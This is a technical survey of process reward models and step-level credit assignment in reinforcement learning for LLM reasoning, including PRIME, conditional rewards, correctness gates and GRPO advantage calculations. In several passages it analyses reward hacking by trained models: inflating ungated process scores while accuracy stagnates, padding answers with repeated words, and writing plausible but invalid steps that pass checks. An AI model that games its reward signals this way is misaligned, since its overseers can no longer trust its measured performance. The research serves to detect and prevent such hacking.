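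The same log ratio follows from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which a model maximises its reward minus a penalty of strength b for moving away from a reference model. The ideally trained model's probability for each solution is the reference probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the implicit reward, up to a constant for each problem. On this derivation, a high step score means that the ideally trained model would write the step more often than the reference model does. An invalid step would still score well if it helped to reach rewarded answers.

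### How well the implicit scores work

Yuan and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to pick one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH problem, with solutions generated by three models. The version described above picked a right answer 48.4% of the time on average, and a version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions reached 50.4%. Their implementation of Math-Shepherd, the continuation-sampling method, was trained on the same solutions and reached 47.8%, but took about 39 times as much computation as the first version. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the implicit PRM.

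The model had part of this performance before the reward training. The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 45.8% when the researchers used its probabilities as scores. Although training on pairs produced a good scorer, it lowered the model's own accuracy on MATH problems from 45.2% to 25.8%.

Choosing among finished solutions mostly tests the total score, which the final-answer labels constrain. Beam search is a harder test of how that total is split among steps, because it scores partial solutions and extends only the best ones. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with several reward models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 100 samples per problem, search guided by the implicit PRM solved 52.6% of MATH problems, compared with 60.7% for search guided by an ordinary model trained to predict final answers. The researchers were promoting a rival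 method and built the implicit PRM themselves, but the result is what one would expect if final-answer labels only loosely determine the split.

The scores also lack an obvious cut-off between good and bad steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used outcome-trained reward models as error detectors, choosing a threshold for each model on grade-school problems with known first errors. Testing therefore still used a small number of step labels.

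### PRIME: retraining the scorer along with the solver

An implicit PRM needs only solutions labeled right or wrong for training, and reinforcement learning already produces these. The PRM can therefore keep learning as the model it scores changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called PRIME that does this.

The solver (the model learning to reason), the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each iteration then goes as follows:

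1. The solver writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. The verifier gives each solution 1 or 0 in mathematics, or the share of tests passed in code.
3. A filter keeps only the problems with a middling success rate.
4. The reward model and the reference model read the remaining solutions, and the log ratios of their probabilities become the token rewards.
5. The reward model trains on the new final-answer labels.
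6. The solver trains on the token rewards and the outcome rewards together.

For the last stage, the advantage of a token is the sum of two parts:

process part = token rewards from this token to the end, each minus a baseline

outcome part = outcome reward − average outcome reward of the other three solutions

The process baseline is the average token reward in the other three solutions. If two of the four solutions are right, the outcome part of a right solution's advantage is 1 − 1/3, or about +0.67. If the process part for one of its tokens is −0.8, that token's total advantage is about −0.13, so training would make the token less likely even though the answer was right.

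Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same training on outcome rewards alone. After 240 iterations, average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% without the token rewards. These averages fluctuate considerably during training. PRIME was at 36.5% after 160 iterations, so a single comparison at 240 may overstate its benefit. Longer runs and runs with 16 solutions per problem still showed gains of about four points. Adding PRIME's token rewards to GRPO produced a smaller gain, from 36.1% to 37.8%.

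The token rewards take relatively little computation because the two models only process text that the solver has already written. An iteration took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with the baseline, but PRIME matched the baseline's final training reward in 40% as many iterations, or about half the time. Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which samples continuations during training. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours.

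The researchers trained one reward model in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then kept it fixed. At first it was more accurate than the reward models that continued to train, but its accuracy fell as the solver changed. The others became more accurate, and the one that started from scratch gave the best results.

Updating the reward model with the verifier's labels protects against one kind of reward hacking. If the solver finds text that the reward model overrates and that leads to wrong answers, the verifier marks those answers wrong and the next update lowers the score. The updates don't correct the score of an invalid step that regularly leads to a right answer, because the verifier's label then supports the high score. Cui and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the solver's steps became more valid. The filter also tends to remove problems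 on which every solution fails, where step scores could have provided a training signal that final answers don't.

Cui and colleagues liken PRIME to potential-based reward shaping, a technique for adding intermediate rewards that provably leaves the best strategy unchanged. The proof requires the added rewards to sum to the same total for every solution to a problem. In PRIME, they sum to the reward model's score, which varies between solutions. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the reward model's scores agree with the verifier's, although retraining brings them closer.

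When Cui and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, PRIME improved very quickly but levelled off after about 50 iterations. They suggested that less varied solutions may have been the cause. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of variety among the weaknesses of existing ways to learn PRMs. Its method also alternates between updating the solver and the PRM, but uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The paper reports that this method outperforms existing ones on mathematics and code.

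### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who ran the beam-search test, make the link between steps and answer explicit. They assume that a solution with a wrong answer enters a "wrong state" at some step, after which it can no longer reach the right answer, and that a solution with a right answer never does. For each step t, their model predicts h(t), the chance that the solution goes wrong at that step given that it was sound until then. The chance that the whole solution stays sound, and so ends in the right answer, is the product

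S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

where T is the number of steps. The reward for step t is ln(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to ln S. Suppose the three steps of a solution have h values of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05. The chance of still being sound goes from 0.95 to 0.38 to 0.36, and the step rewards are −0.05, −0.92 and −0.05. Each reward is the logarithm of the chance after the step divided by the chance before it. With perfect training the implicit reward comes close to the same quantity, multiplied by b.

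Scores of this kind can be compared between solutions because they all estimate the same probability. A partial solution with a score of 0.38 should have a 38% chance of still being on course, whether the problem is in algebra or geometry. Implicit rewards, by contrast, contain an unknown constant for each problem, and methods that only rank the steps within a solution don't set a scale. Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled solutions to different problems and ranked them by score. Of the models they tested, theirs was the best at placing correct solutions near the top.

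The method relies on sampling more than its formula suggests. For each wrong solution, training uses the position of the first wrong step, which the researchers took from Math-Shepherd's sampled labels. Without those positions, the model's accuracy at choosing among 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a simple majority vote. With positions for half the wrong solutions, accuracy was 55.0%. Final labels alone don't determine the step scores, because many different sets of scores can have a product that matches the same label, as with a sum.

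In reinforcement learning, the researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the reward model fixed. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Step reward | Verifier used in training? | Average accuracy | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | no | 36.9 | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| Conditional | no | 48.5 | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| None | yes | 43.7 | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| PRIME | yes | 44.5 | 81.2 | 26.6 |
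| Conditional | yes | 49.7 | 80.4 | 33.3 |

Training with the conditional reward alone gave better results than training with the verifier alone, which is surprising for a learned score. The gap in average accuracy was 4.9 points, but it falls to 3.2 without AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model trained with the conditional reward solved 13, the one trained with the verifier solved 9, and the one trained with both solved 10.

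Zhang, Shan and colleagues also claim that their reward resists hacking. With the ordinary PRM, the measured reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solver filled its answers with repeated lines. In one example, it solves most of a problem about an arithmetic sequence and then repeats the word "Let" over and over. With the conditional reward, accuracy kept improving and this repetition did not take over. One likely reason is that no step can score above zero, so padding cannot add to the total. This can't be the whole explanation, because taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also keeps them at or below zero, and training on those scores still failed because the answers became very short.

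The evidence covers only crude reward hacking, which shows up in length, repetition or accuracy. A solver that learned to write plausible invalid steps on the way to right answers would pass all three checks. The reward model's training even encourages this, because it lowers h at every step of every solution with a right answer, including the invalid steps. This trains the model to give such steps a reward near zero, the highest available.

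The underlying difficulty is the assumption that errors persist. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also assumes that once a partial solution contains an error, every extension of it is erroneous. This is reasonable as a definition of validity, since the invalid step remains in the solution. But the final answer can still be right, because models often notice and correct their mistakes.

### Allowing for repairs

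Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop the assumption that errors persist. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. The score after each step is

chance sound now = chance sound before × (1 − break) + chance unsound before × repair

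If the h values in the earlier example are used as break probabilities, the solution has a 0.38 chance of being sound after step 2. If step 3 has a repair probability of 0.7, that chance rises to 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.62 × 0.7, or about 0.80. Under conditional reward modelling, it would be 0.36. A high score means the reasoning the solution now relies on probably has no unresolved error. This is closer to validity than the other scores are, but it describes the current state of the solution, not the latest step alone.

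Allowing for repairs also changes what the model learns from a right answer. Without repairs, a right answer implies that step 2 was sound. If a repair at step 3 is likely, a right answer lowers the break probability of step 2 only about an eighth as strongly, by Gan and colleagues' formula. A fluent but invalid step can therefore keep its low score even when the final answer is right, as long as the model recognises the later correction. However, a sentence announcing a correction might raise the score without correcting anything.

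A solution that was sound throughout and one that went wrong and recovered get the same label if only the final answer is checked. Gan and colleagues therefore also train on a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. They report that their process reward model (PRM) outperforms the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their PRM uses a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, so the changes in training may not account for all of the difference.

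### Comparing steps with a reference solution

For many questions, a verifier cannot reliably match answers because a right answer can take many forms. Some researchers instead reward reasoning that makes the model more likely to produce a known reference answer. *P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, extends this idea to individual steps, using questions about Wikipedia passages and medicine.

The solver first sees the question together with its answer and writes several lines of reasoning that lead from one to the other. The method keeps the one that makes the answer most probable, and this becomes the reference solution. It then cuts each ordinary attempt into equal pieces and scores the text up to the end of each piece:

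step score = ln P(rest of the reference solution | question, attempt so far) − ln P(the same text | question, masked attempt)

The method tries different starting points in the reference solution and takes the largest gain. The subtraction removes credit for text that would be probable anyway. The last piece's score is instead the log probability of the reference answer after the whole attempt. The method then averages the scores into one number for the attempt, giving later pieces more weight, so it does not give each step its own advantage.

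An attempt scores high when it makes some remaining part of the reference solution easier to predict. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Path Faithfulness Reward", but it measures how closely the attempt resembles the reference solution's route, not whether the text reflects what produced the answer. A valid step could therefore score badly because it follows a different route. A fluent but invalid step could score well if it introduces the right quantities or states a later conclusion without support. The reference solution may also contain flaws, since the solver wrote it knowing the answer and the filter tests only how probable it makes that answer.

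The solver's own probabilities supply both the reference solution and the step scores, so the same error can affect both. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that the less rewards depend on independent evidence, the more vulnerable they are to correlated errors and exploitation. Zhong and colleagues limit this risk by using the step scores only when every attempt at a question fails. If any attempt succeeds, the outcome reward alone ranks the correctly formatted attempts, so the step scores cannot rank a failed attempt above a successful one.

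## What changes when step credit is paid only for correct answers?

Zhong and colleagues use step scores only when every attempt at a question fails. Many other researchers take the opposite precaution and give process reward only when the final answer is correct. This rule, a correctness gate, prevents a model from being rewarded for wrong answers that look well reasoned. Its side effects depend on the exact formula and on how many solutions in a group are correct.

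### Three ways to combine the rewards

Let o be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p be the solution's process score (between 0 and 1), and let w be the weight on that score. Three common ways to combine them are

additive reward = o + w × p

gated reward = o + w × o × p

product reward = o × p

A wrong answer still receives w × p under the additive reward but nothing under the other two. The gated reward gives at least 1 for a right answer, whereas the product reward gives only p, so under the product reward a right answer with a process score of zero receives no more than a wrong one.

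The table shows the resulting advantages for solutions A to D from the first example, with w = 1.

| Solution | Answer | p | Outcome only | Additive | Gated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | +1 | +1.36 | +1.33 | +1.63 |
| B | right | 0.3 | +1 | +0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 0.8 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.97 | −0.82 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | −1 | −1.36 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

All three formulas rank A above B, which the outcome reward cannot do. The additive reward also ranks C above D, and C's penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.40 because its reasoning scores well. If w were above 2, C would get a higher reward than B, and training would make the wrong solution more likely and the right one less likely.

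The gated reward treats C and D alike again. It also raises B's advantage from 0.40 to 0.60, because the wrong solutions no longer receive the process reward that had pulled up the group mean. Under the product reward, B gets 0.3, which happens to equal the group mean, so training doesn't make B more likely even though its answer is right.

Other versions often reduce to one of these three. For example, *ETR* (2026) gives a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 1 plus a weighted shaping term for a right one. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling every reward has no effect. ETR's reward is therefore equivalent to the gated reward with half the weight on the shaping term.

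The additive reward can reinforce a wrong answer even when w is 1. Suppose one of four solutions is right and has a process score of 0.5, while the three wrong ones score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong solution that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.42.

Additive process rewards have risen during training while task performance fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes an agent whose rewards for desirable behaviour rose while its accuracy fell. Giving those rewards only for correct answers stopped this. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trains agents to edit video, a process reward with a fixed weight kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome reward declined. The paper suggests that the agents overused rewarded behaviours, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting, and ran out of turns to finish the task.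 Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score on three of the task types to 0.568, about level with the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

### Groups that are all wrong or all right

The formulas differ most in groups where the outcome reward gives no signal. If every answer is wrong, the gated and product rewards are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The additive reward still ranks the solutions by process score. With scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so training reinforces the wrong solution with the highest process score.

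Lowering w doesn't help here, because w multiplies both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels out. A weight of 0.01 gives the same four advantages as a weight of 1. This follows from a formula that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives for rewards that favour short answers. In that paper's experiments, adding a length term to the task reward reduced task performance at every weight tried, while multiplying the task reward by a length factor did not. This fits the advice in *What Broke & Why* to gate the extra rewards instead of adjusting their weights.

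When step credit depends on a correct answer, the model gets no signal from problems it can't yet solve. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies this condition only in a second stage of training. In the first stage, it breaks hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers and rewards the model for each one it gets right in sequence. Once the model solves more problems, the reward becomes answer correctness multiplied by a process score. To compute that score, a judge model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The score rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the other labels and with length.

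With Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO reached an average accuracy of 55.8% on mathematics and science benchmarks. The first stage alone reached 65.9%, and adding the gated stage raised this only to 66.4%. The gated stage had a larger effect on the reasoning, raising the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and making solutions 16% shorter. On a second training set, the gated stage added 2.4 points of accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain on both sets came from the sub-questions, which gave the model a signal on problems where the gate would have given none.

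*What Broke & Why* gives a similar warning. The gate for its agent used a partial-credit score, which was above zero often enough for the extra rewards to have an effect. For tasks where almost every attempt fails, it recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, giving partial credit, or gradually increasing the difficulty. Other rules, including the one in *VeriGate* (2026), are meant to use step scores on wrong answers while still relying on the verifier.

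In an all-correct group, the gate lets process scores through, so the model can learn to prefer better reasoning on problems it already solves. But GRPO magnifies small differences here too. Process scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 become advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and w again cancels out. If the scorer's typical error is more than 0.01, much of this ranking is noise, but it affects the model as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

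*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses two safeguards against this. It skips any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001, and it limits advantages to between −3 and +3. Neither has much effect. The first would not skip the group in the example, whose standard deviation is about 0.011, roughly a hundred times the threshold. The second never applies, because the paper uses groups of eight, in which no normalised advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, in magnitude.

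### When GRPO penalises a right answer

GRPO gives a negative advantage to any solution whose reward is below the group mean. Under the gated reward, a right solution earns 1 + w × p. If a share c of the group is right, and those solutions have a mean process score of m, the group mean is c × (1 + w × m). GRPO therefore penalises a right solution when

p < c × m − (1 − c) ÷ w

The product reward behaves like the gated reward with a very large w, so the last term disappears and the threshold is c × m. GRPO penalises correct solutions whose process scores are below this threshold, which the table gives for m = 0.8.

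| Right answers in a group of eight | Gated, w = 0.1 | Gated, w = 1 | Gated, w = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | never | never | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 6 | never | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 7 | never | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The threshold rises as the model gets better at a problem. With w = 1, the gate never penalises a right answer when at least half the group is wrong. Once all eight answers are right, it penalises every solution with a below-average process score. This is useful if the scores are accurate, because it discourages correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, but it discourages good solutions if the scores are inaccurate.

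Li, Sun and Zhao give correctness a weight of 0.25 and process reward a weight of 0.75, so w = 3. Their process score is the share of a solution's steps whose results match those of a reference solution. Suppose four of eight answers are right, three of them match the reference at every step, and the fourth takes a valid but different route with no matching steps. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.21. The fourth solution has a process score of zero, below the threshold, so training makes it less likely even though half the group got the answer wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a valid alternative may receive incomplete credit, but under GRPO this can become a penalty.

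The additive reward can penalise right answers too. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse this for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They argue that GRPO penalises some correct proof exactly when correct proofs earn less on average than the group as a whole. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the problem is more common than it suggests. For example, if three correct proofs earn 2, 2 and 1 and a failed one earns 0.5, the correct proofs average 1.67 and the whole group averages 1.375. The third correct proof still gets a negative advantage because its reward is below the group mean.

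They solve this by letting correctness set the sign of the advantage and the other rewards set only its size. They rescale the other rewards so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A correct solution's advantage is its rescaled reward, and a wrong solution's advantage is its rescaled reward minus 1. For solutions A to D, using p as the other reward, the advantages would be +1, +0.14, −0.14 and −1. When the share of correct proofs in a group exceeds a set threshold, they go back to ordinary GRPO, which can then penalise correct proofs for poor style.

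In the experiments, the other rewards favoured short proofs with little repetition. The table compares three ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MiniF2F (% proved) | MathOlympiadBench (problems solved) | PutnamBench (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8 | 61 | 27 |
| Plain sum of rewards | 83.2 | 59 | 24 |
| Correctness sets the sign | 85.3 | 62 | 31 |

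The plain sum shortened the proofs but lowered the success rate. Negative advantages for correct proofs may be only part of the reason, because the other two rewards could together outweigh correctness. Correctness contributed +1 or −1, and each of the other two ranged from −1 to +1 with the same weight. A short, non-repetitive failed proof could score almost +1, while a long, repetitive correct proof could score almost −1. The version with the best results also trained on a larger share of hard problems than the other two, so the new rule may not explain its whole lead.

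### Accuracy against process score

According to *What Broke & Why*, the gate left the model unable to raise its reward by getting worse. For a single answer, this is true, since changing it from right to wrong always loses reward. Across many answers, however, a model can make up for lower accuracy with higher process scores. The average gated reward is

accuracy × (1 + w × mean process score of the right solutions)

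Consider two versions of a model with different habits:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean p of right solutions | Average reward, w = 1 | Average reward, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 65% | 0.9 | 1.235 | 0.709 |
| Untidy | 80% | 0.3 | 1.040 | 0.824 |

When w = 1, the tidy model earns more reward than the untidy one, even though it gets 15 percentage points fewer answers right. The two earn the same reward when w is about 0.43, and the untidy model earns more when w = 0.1.

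The weight w limits how much accuracy a model can trade for a higher process score. Since the process score p lies between 0 and 1, raising it can multiply the reward by at most 1 + w. This could offset the loss of at most half of the right answers with w = 1, and about a tenth of them with w = 0.1. The product reward has no such limit. A model that is right 10% of the time with p = 0.9 gets a higher average reward than one that is right 80% of the time with p = 0.1.

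This calculation suggests choosing a small weight w, but GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Making w small protects accuracy in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but makes no difference when every answer in the group is right. Li, Lou and colleagues tested a gated length penalty as a baseline, and their results show how much this might matter. The penalty applied only to right answers and had a weight of just 0.01. On hard AIME problems, accuracy was 41.4%, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. On the easier MATH500, it fell from 87.2% to 76.0%, and the average solution shrank from 5,788 tokens to 1,349.

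The researchers attribute this to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easier problems. The bias likely arises in groups where every answer is correct, which are common on easy problems. In these groups, the length penalty determines the entire advantage, however small its weight. A gated process score would have the same influence, and whether it did harm would depend on which kinds of reasoning it scored highly.

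### Gating single steps

A gate on a whole solution still gives every step the same advantage. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, He, Mu and colleagues (2025) introduce TP-GRPO, which can instead lower the advantage of one part of a correct solution. They train models that write out long reasoning, often with false starts and corrections, before giving a short answer.

A judge model reads the reasoning of a correct solution and finds places where the text itself acknowledges a mistake, for example after "wait". It then traces the mistake to the earliest step responsible and judges the steps in between. Neighbouring steps with the same verdict are one "thought". The advantages are

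correct thought: outcome advantage

wrong thought: outcome advantage − α × share of the group that is right

where α is 1 in the experiments. To produce these values, TP-GRPO places a positive reward at the end of each correct thought and an equal negative one at the end of each wrong thought, except for the last thought, which gets the outcome advantage. The advantage at any point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Correct and wrong thoughts alternate, so most of the rewards cancel.

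If the judge marks the second step of a correct three-step solution as wrong, in a group of four with two right answers, the rewards at the ends of its steps are +0.5, −0.5 and +1. The advantages of the steps are then +1, +0.5 and +1. If this solution replaced B in the original group, with a process score of two thirds, a gated reward on the whole solution with w = 1 would instead give all three steps an advantage of +0.87. This would lower the advantage of the two good steps as well as the bad one.

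Even in TP-GRPO, the wrong step in this example still gets a positive advantage. In a group of eight, the result depends on how many answers are right:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of correct thoughts | Advantage of wrong thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.00 |

Wrong thoughts become less likely only when more than about 68% of the answers in the group are correct. He and colleagues designed it this way so that the model keeps experimenting on hard problems and tidies up its reasoning on easier ones. Correct thoughts never get more than the outcome advantage, so a model cannot raise its reward by adding more of them.

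TP-GRPO also changes how training treats wrong answers. The judge compares the reasoning with the short final answer, and thoughts that the final answer does not use get an advantage of zero instead of a negative advantage. This avoids penalizing ideas that may have been good but played no part in the failure.

After TP-GRPO training on 700 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 50.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% after ordinary GRPO training on 4,250 problems. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 67.2% after TP-GRPO training on 1,070 problems and 65.3% after 400 steps of GRPO. The difference in problem counts overstates TP-GRPO's advantage because, before counting training steps, He and colleagues discarded solutions that received no process reward. Only the GRPO baseline included a penalty for moving away from the original model. He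 and colleagues also chose the smaller model's checkpoint partly by its results on one of the test sets.

The judge does not need to be able to solve the problems, because it relies on text in the solution that acknowledges an error. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave almost the same results as one with 32 billion. But the judge misses errors that the text never acknowledges. The four-coin solution that Ye and colleagues described has unsupported deductions, a right answer and no acknowledged error, so TP-GRPO would probably leave its advantage unchanged.

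### A direct test in code generation

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Posterior-GRPO, provides the clearest comparison of gated and ungated rewards. The models being trained write out their reasoning and then a program. A separate reward model scores the reasoning as a whole, and tests check the program.

To train the reward model, they had a model with 32 billion parameters write reasoning for programming problems and then rewrite it to be better or worse. The rewriting changed its factual accuracy, its logical rigour or the connections between its steps. This gave three kinds of pairs: improved against degraded, improved against original, and original against degraded. The reward model learned to give the better text in each pair a higher score, by minimising

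loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of better text − score of worse text)))

The loss is small when the better text scores much higher. This training needs no step labels or human judgments. Of the three kinds of pairs, those of improved and degraded text were the most useful, perhaps because they differed most clearly in quality, but using all three kinds worked best.

Fan and colleagues also built a test set of 219 pairs of reasoning texts from actual attempts at programming problems. Each pair had one sound text and one flawed one, and people checked the labels. The 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the sound text in 62.6% of the pairs, and the much larger GPT-4-Turbo did so in 63.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model was fairly weak at judging real reasoning, although it did far better on an existing benchmark that compares right and wrong solutions.

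In reinforcement learning, they used the gated reward with w = 1, plus a small addition for correct formatting:

reward = format + outcome + (outcome × process score)

The outcome is 1 only if the program passes every test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training. GRPO without the process score raised this to 54.9%, and ReCode raised it to 58.5%.

On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones, but stayed at 9.7% on hard ones. The percentages fit sets of 41 easy and 53 medium problems, so the gains amount to about four and three problems. The lack of improvement on hard problems is what one would expect if the model rarely solves them and so rarely receives step credit, but the sets are too small to confirm this.

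The same reward model also helped with other models and tasks. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 36.1%, up from 32.5% with GRPO. With a mathematics model, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, although accuracy on the largest of them, MATH500, stayed at 83.0%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

To test the gate itself, Fan and colleagues compared three rewards over the first 500 training steps:

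- *Hard gate:* the process score counts only if the program passes every test.
- *Soft gate:* the process score counts in proportion to the share of tests the program passes.
- *Direct addition:* the process score always counts in full.

The hard gate gave the best results on LiveCodeBench, and direct addition gave the worst. With direct addition, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on the programming problems stagnated. With the hard gate, the score rose gradually and stayed moderate as performance improved.

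This is strong evidence that the model was exploiting the ungated score. The speed of the rise fits the algebra, because direct addition lets the process score influence every group, including those where all the programs fail. The soft gate only partly fixes this, since a program that passes 80% of its tests still receives 80% of its process score. The researchers tried direct addition only at full weight, so they did not test whether a smaller weight would have been enough in mixed groups. In groups where every program had the same outcome, the weight would have made no difference.

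### Visual search and multimodal reasoning

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends the gate to training agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on one region after another. An agent can look in the wrong places and still guess correctly, especially when the question has only a few possible answers.

Researchers recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 questions and turned the mouse movements into short descriptions of where each person looked and what they found. A judge model compares the agent's search with the person's and gives the agent a process score based on five criteria, such as whether it found enough evidence for its answer. The agent never sees the human record. Its training uses the product reward, which is zero for a wrong answer, so the judge needs to score only searches that end in a right answer.

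For a model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 31.4% after initial fine-tuning, 34.0% after GRPO on outcome rewards and 44.3% after HaPRL. Three other models also improved more with HaPRL than with outcome rewards, by 2.5 to 6.3 points. The gains suggest that although the product reward tends to penalise some right answers, this did little harm here, perhaps because the human records made the scores informative.

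The researchers also claim that outcome rewards make search worse. On the hardest benchmark, outcome training raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the average process score of correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. Those percentages fit a set of 106 questions, so the comparison is between seven correct answers and nine. Across all six benchmarks, the process score barely changed, from 82.0 before outcome training to 82.1 after. HaPRL raised it to 84.8, but HaPRL trains the model to increase this score.

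How well the gate works depends on the scorer. When Chen and colleagues had the judge score searches without the human records, accuracy was 36.4%, only 2.4 points above outcome training. When they gave the judge the record for a different question, accuracy fell to 28.6%, lower than with outcome rewards alone and lower than before reinforcement learning. The gate was in place throughout, so no wrong answer received any process reward. But the misleading scores could still do harm by ranking the right answers badly and pushing some of them below the group mean.

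Li, Sun and Zhao report accuracy gains of 3.6 to 4.4 points across three sizes of model that answer questions about images and diagrams. The gains are relative to the original models, and the training also included supervised fine-tuning and exercises in finding errors. They did not compare the full method with outcome rewards alone or test it without the gate, so their results provide little evidence of how much the gate contributed.

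### Flawed solutions that pass the gate

Any solution with a correct final answer receives step credit, even if its reasoning is flawed. If the scorer gives such a flawed solution 0.3, the same as B, the gated reward lowers its advantage from +1 to +0.60. If the scorer mistakenly gives it 0.9, the same as A, its advantage returns to +1, and the process reward no longer discourages the flawed reasoning. If the flawed solution gets 0.9 and A's sound reasoning gets only 0.3, the flawed solution's advantage rises to +1.33, and training reinforces it more strongly than it would without a process reward.

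The gate also limits process reward to solutions with correct answers, where some scorers are least reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that on olympiad problems, a PRM trained on continuation labels can miss almost every error in solutions that reach the right answer. With such a scorer, the gate would exclude the easily detected errors, which usually come with wrong answers, and most of the remaining errors would still receive high scores.

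A gate also doesn't prevent a model from inflating its process score on correct answers. If a style of writing raises the score without affecting the answer, correct solutions written that way still get a higher reward. The moderate scores in ReCode's gated run suggest that either the model did not learn such a style within 500 steps, or whatever inflated the score in the ungated run also led to failing programs.

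Fan and colleagues' method also does not check that the program follows the reasoning, because the reward model scores only the reasoning and the tests check only the program. When building their test set, the researchers found flawed reasoning followed by programs that passed, and they discarded examples in which the code did not carry out the stated plan. During training, polished reasoning followed by a working program based on a different idea would earn the full reward.

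The evidence that ReCode improved the reasoning itself is mostly indirect. In one problem about perfect squares, the model trained with ReCode considers negative numbers, while the model trained with GRPO overlooks them. The reward model scores the two texts at 0.22 and 0.06, but the same reward model supplied the training signal.

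## How else can step scores be combined with the final answer?

A correctness gate gives no credit for good steps in a wrong solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a PRM to examine 3,000 wrong solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote during training. In 88% of them, the PRM accepted at least one step before the first error, and these openings made up 34% of the steps on average.

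On hard problems, a model may have only wrong solutions to learn from. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH training problems. One pass of GRPO training reduced this share only to 39.9%, and on a harder set it fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. But rewarding the steps in these solutions can teach a model to write plausible but wrong solutions, as happened in ReCode when the process score counted whether or not the solution was correct.

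Some researchers still add step rewards everywhere. For example, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) normalises outcome and step rewards separately and sums the two advantages. Four other methods restrict what the step rewards can influence.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

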